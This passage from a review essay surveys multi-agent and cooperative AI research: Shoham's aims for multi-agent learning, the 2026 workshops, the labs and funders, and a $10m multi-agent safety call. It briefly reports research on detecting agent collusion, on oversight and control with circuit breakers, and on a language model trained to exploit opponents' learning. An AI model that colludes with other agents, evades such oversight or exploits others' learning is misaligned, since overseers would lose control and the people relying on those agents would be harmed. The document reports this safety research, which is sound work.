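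Multi-agent reinforcement learning has roots in economics. In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the opponent has made each move so far. AI researchers took up learning in games much later. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, recall that it was still possible to list all the AI papers on the subject in 2003, but no longer three years later. Methods adapted from single-agent learning worked well when players' payoffs were either opposed or identical, but less well in games between these extremes.

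Cooperative AI is the newest of the four. Seven of the eight people who proposed it in 2020 worked at DeepMind. They called it a bet that AI researchers would learn more about cooperation by talking to one another, and to biologists, economists and political scientists, than by working separately. They also thought it better to start early, because cooperation depends on shared conventions and institutions, and poor ones could become hard to change once many AI systems rely on them.

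### What is multi-agent learning for?

Shoham and colleagues complained that researchers were pursuing different aims without saying so, which made their results hard to compare. They used this game to show why learning among several agents is unusual. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

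Down gives Row a higher payoff than up, whatever Column does. But if Row always plays down, Column learns to play left, and Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If Row always plays up, Column learns to play right, and Row gets 3 and Column gets 2. Row therefore does better by always playing up, even though up is the dominated action.

Whether a program that always plays up is a good learner depends on which of five aims a researcher has:

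- Computational: researchers use learning to calculate something about a game, such as an equilibrium. The program fails, because the only equilibrium of a single round is down and left.
- Descriptive: they want a model of how people, animals or organisations learn. The program succeeds only if real players behave like it.
- Normative: they look for learning rules that are best responses to one another. The program fails against a Column that uses fictitious play, because Row could gain by sometimes playing down.
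- Prescriptive and cooperative: they want agents with a shared goal to do well together. The program succeeds if the goal is the total payoff, which is 5 instead of 3.
- Prescriptive and non-cooperative: they want one agent to earn as much as possible against a chosen class of opponents. The program beats always playing down, by 3 to 2, but it could do better.

Shoham and colleagues didn't claim their list was complete, and it omits two aims that matter in this field. Mechanism designers want to change the game itself, and safety researchers want to protect people who aren't players.

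### The workshops of 2026

These aims divide the field, as the academic workshops of 2026 show. The Games, Agents, and Incentives Workshop, which met at AAMAS on 26 May, merged three older workshops on cooperative games, electronic commerce and collective choice. Its *Call for Papers* covers long-standing questions in computer science and economics, such as how to compute equilibria, run auctions, combine votes and divide resources fairly.

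The Strategic Engineering workshop took place at AAMAS the day before. Its organisers asked how to turn descriptions into games, how to judge a model of an open-ended situation, and whether such models could teach people to cooperate. They hoped for agents that could mediate disputes, guide diplomacy or renegotiate a utility bill without help.

The workshop on mechanism design at ICLR in April was more commercial. Six of its twelve organisers work for Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, and the organisers invited reports of real uses in advertising and cloud markets. NExT-Game, at ICML in July, was about a "translation gap" between theory and practice. Classical theory studies long-run behaviour under known rules, while modern agents keep learning in environments they don't fully know. The organisers also worried about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many agents depend on the same few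 models. Tuomas Sandholm, who helped build the poker program Libratus, was on both programmes.

Theorists at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) have taken more interest in AI alignment. SIGecom's *Workshops* (2026) lists ten half-day meetings on 6 July, including one on game theory with language models and another on using incentives to align AI.

*The First Workshop on Interpreting Agent Behavior* (IAB) meets at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in Sydney on 11 December. Its organisers point out that benchmarks measure whether an agent succeeded but not what it did along the way. They want to study agents' logs with methods that social scientists use to find patterns in human behaviour, which applies the descriptive aim to machines. The workshop's *GLEE Competition* invited entrants to submit agents to play the games in the GLEE benchmark described earlier.

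### Laboratories and companies

Vincent Conitzer leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Its researchers develop the decision theory and game theory that advanced agents would need to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. The lab also runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme. At Oxford, Jakob Foerster's group studies agents that anticipate and influence one another's learning, as the LOLA agents did.

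Companies spread the work across research, safety and product teams. Google DeepMind released OpenSpiel and strategicwm, Anthropic ran the experiments described earlier on groups of agents, and Google Research organised one of the EC workshops. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025) reports that Graepel, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda, leads a Google DeepMind team working on what may follow the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

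Few people work full-time on the theory of how several AI systems can be safe together. *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the effort is equivalent to ten full-time researchers. But one of the works it lists, Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks, has more than 40 authors, so many people must contribute a small part of their time.

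### Who pays for it

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on cooperation involving advanced AI. It started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to its job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer*. In September 2026 the foundation named its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, who came from the UK AI Security Institute (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

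By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 grants, worth about $3 million in total. The two largest, at $500,000 each, funded the setting up of Conitzer's lab and a Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. Foerster's group received £166,370, which paid for its first postdoctoral researcher. A smaller grant funded a 2023 contest that tested how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners and drew 672 entries from 117 teams.

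The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports doctoral students. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) names 14 fellows, chosen from 240 applicants, 35% more than the year before. They include Akash Agrawal, who worked on the multi-agent off-switch game, and Shashank Reddy Chirra, who worked on the programs that coordinate with strangers. Another fellow plans to plant decoy agents in a group to test whether the others will collude with them. The top applicants could get up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses. For the next round, the foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but nothing for tuition or living costs.

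Public funding in Britain is larger. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and game theory is one of several subjects it covers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, runs a programme called Scaling Trust for agents that must deal with one another securely. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at nearly £50 million. Most of the first teams are building open-source tools. A team at Cambridge, for example, embeds watermarks in robots' movements. Two other teams work on theory, including models that produce a checkable proof with each answer.

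### The call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents that belong to different owners (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). That is about three times the total of the 12 earlier grants. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, runs the call, and Google's charitable arm also supports it. Grants last one or two years. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* sets two tiers, one up to $300,000 and the other from $300,000 to $1 million.

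Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four clusters:

1. Sandboxes and testbeds. The funders want realistic, repeatable simulations in which many advanced agents interact over long periods, with tools, memory and limited budgets.
2. The science of agent networks. Researchers would study how a group's behaviour follows from its members' traits, and whether it changes suddenly as the group grows.
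3. Agent infrastructure. This covers the systems that identify agents, track their reputations and make their promises binding. The funders prefer to test and strengthen existing systems, because widely used ones are hard to replace.
4. Oversight and control. Projects would look for ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents that caused it and limit the damage, for example with circuit breakers that halt a group's activity.

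The funders expect the other three clusters to depend on the testbeds. They also exclude any solution that requires one party to control all the agents. That rules out the single shared agent that often outperformed teams in *Worse Together*, since rival owners are unlikely to agree on one.

The partners planned to name the winners in autumn 2026. As of late October, the Cooperative AI Foundation had posted no awards.

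Google DeepMind both funds this research and develops the agents it concerns. The company argues in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that no single laboratory can solve the problem and that independent researchers are needed to make safety standards transparent. Its grants may help with that, but the company still helped decide which questions the funding call covers.

### Are toy models worth funding?

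The call excludes "toy systems". A proposal about repeated matrix games or simple auctions can qualify only if it has "a concrete and credible methodology" for extending the results to agents that use language, tools and lasting memory in realistic conditions.

Tests by Cobben and colleagues support this caution. Models defected in the prisoner's dilemma far more often when they saw only the payoffs than when the game was presented as a story. Results from the payoffs-only version would have been a poor guide to the models' behaviour in the story, let alone in a real negotiation.

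The argument is older than language models. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied to Shoham and colleagues with the example of robot soccer, in which each of the 22 players decides what to do ten times a second with incomplete information. Soccer is formally a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding its equilibria and thought that modelling it as one did little to help anyone play it. Stone also pointed to US government auctions of radio spectrum, which game theorists often count as a success. The designers had to simplify the situation so much that bidders repeatedly found ways to exploit the rules.

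Theorists reply that understanding comes from simple models. Shoham and colleagues needed only a four-cell payoff table to show that learning and teaching are inseparable, and they argued that the field's basic problems already appear in games whose rules everyone knows. In a realistic simulation, many things change at once, so a researcher may see what happened without learning why. Anthropic's study has this problem, since it doesn't establish why Mythos 5 makes truces. Methods can also be useful well beyond the games that inspired them. Dafoe and colleagues note that researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation for poker and later used it to improve learning in mixed-motive games.

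The two sides are closer than this suggests. Shoham and colleagues wanted researchers to test algorithms on a broad range of games, because many algorithms that satisfy a formal criterion fail in practice. Stone accepted that some complex situations, including a computerised trading contest, had been simplified successfully. The call also cites Tennenholtz's work on program equilibrium and Agrawal and colleagues' off-switch game, which both use small formal models.

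There is still disagreement about who has to connect the models to real agents, and when. The call requires theorists to do so in their proposals, although its first cluster includes a similar open question about when simulation results hold in real use. The requirement is reasonable for a $10 million fund meant to produce practical results within two years, but it would be a bad rule for the whole field, because theorists often can't know in advance which results will apply to real agents. They can get funding for some of this less predictable work from the Alignment Project and ARIA's theory track.

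### Does strategic skill help or harm others?

A more strategic agent can be a better partner or better at exploiting people, and both are possible in Shoham and colleagues' game. If Column uses fictitious play, it chooses right as long as Row has played up more than a third of the time. Row can therefore play up just over a third of the time and down otherwise. Row then averages about 3.67 and Column about 0.67, which is less than Column got before Row began to teach.

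Now suppose Column is strategic too, and will switch permanently to left the first time Row plays down. Row can play down and get 4 once, then 2 in every later round, or keep playing up and get 3 every round, so a patient Row keeps playing up.

| Who is strategic | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 |
| Row only | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

Dafoe and colleagues propose more generally that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit society. They give three reasons. Cooperation by definition helps those who take part, so any harm to others is a side effect. Gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as chess training does when both players get it. In biology and history, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones.

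The second reason depends on the skill being widely shared, and it may not be. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, a language model trained to shape its opponent's learning earned far more than an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Owners who can pay for better agents could have the same advantage over those who can't. Dafoe and colleagues also concede that the argument is weaker for abilities that destroy things instead of transferring them. The historical argument is also incomplete, because a group can outcompete its rivals without treating its own members or its neighbours well.

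The funders of the 2026 call are more cautious. Schmidt Sciences excludes work that mainly makes agents more capable, including better at cooperating in general, unless it has a clear safety purpose. This is partly because the call is meant for research that markets wouldn't pay for, and companies already have good reason to build agents that negotiate well. The rule would probably exclude a project like Strat-Reasoner, whose training raised a model's scores by an average of 22.1% across several games. He and colleagues consider such improvements urgent because language models still do badly in situations like diplomatic negotiation. Agents that are bad at strategy can also cause harm, by misjudging a rival or letting others exploit their owners.

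Dafoe and colleagues suggest a middle course of favouring skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Two candidates are sending messages that the receiver is free to ignore and making contracts that bind every party, unlike one-sided commitments, which can also serve as threats. But these skills may not be safe in practice, since both non-binding messages and binding contracts led to more crashes in Cobben and colleagues' game of chicken.
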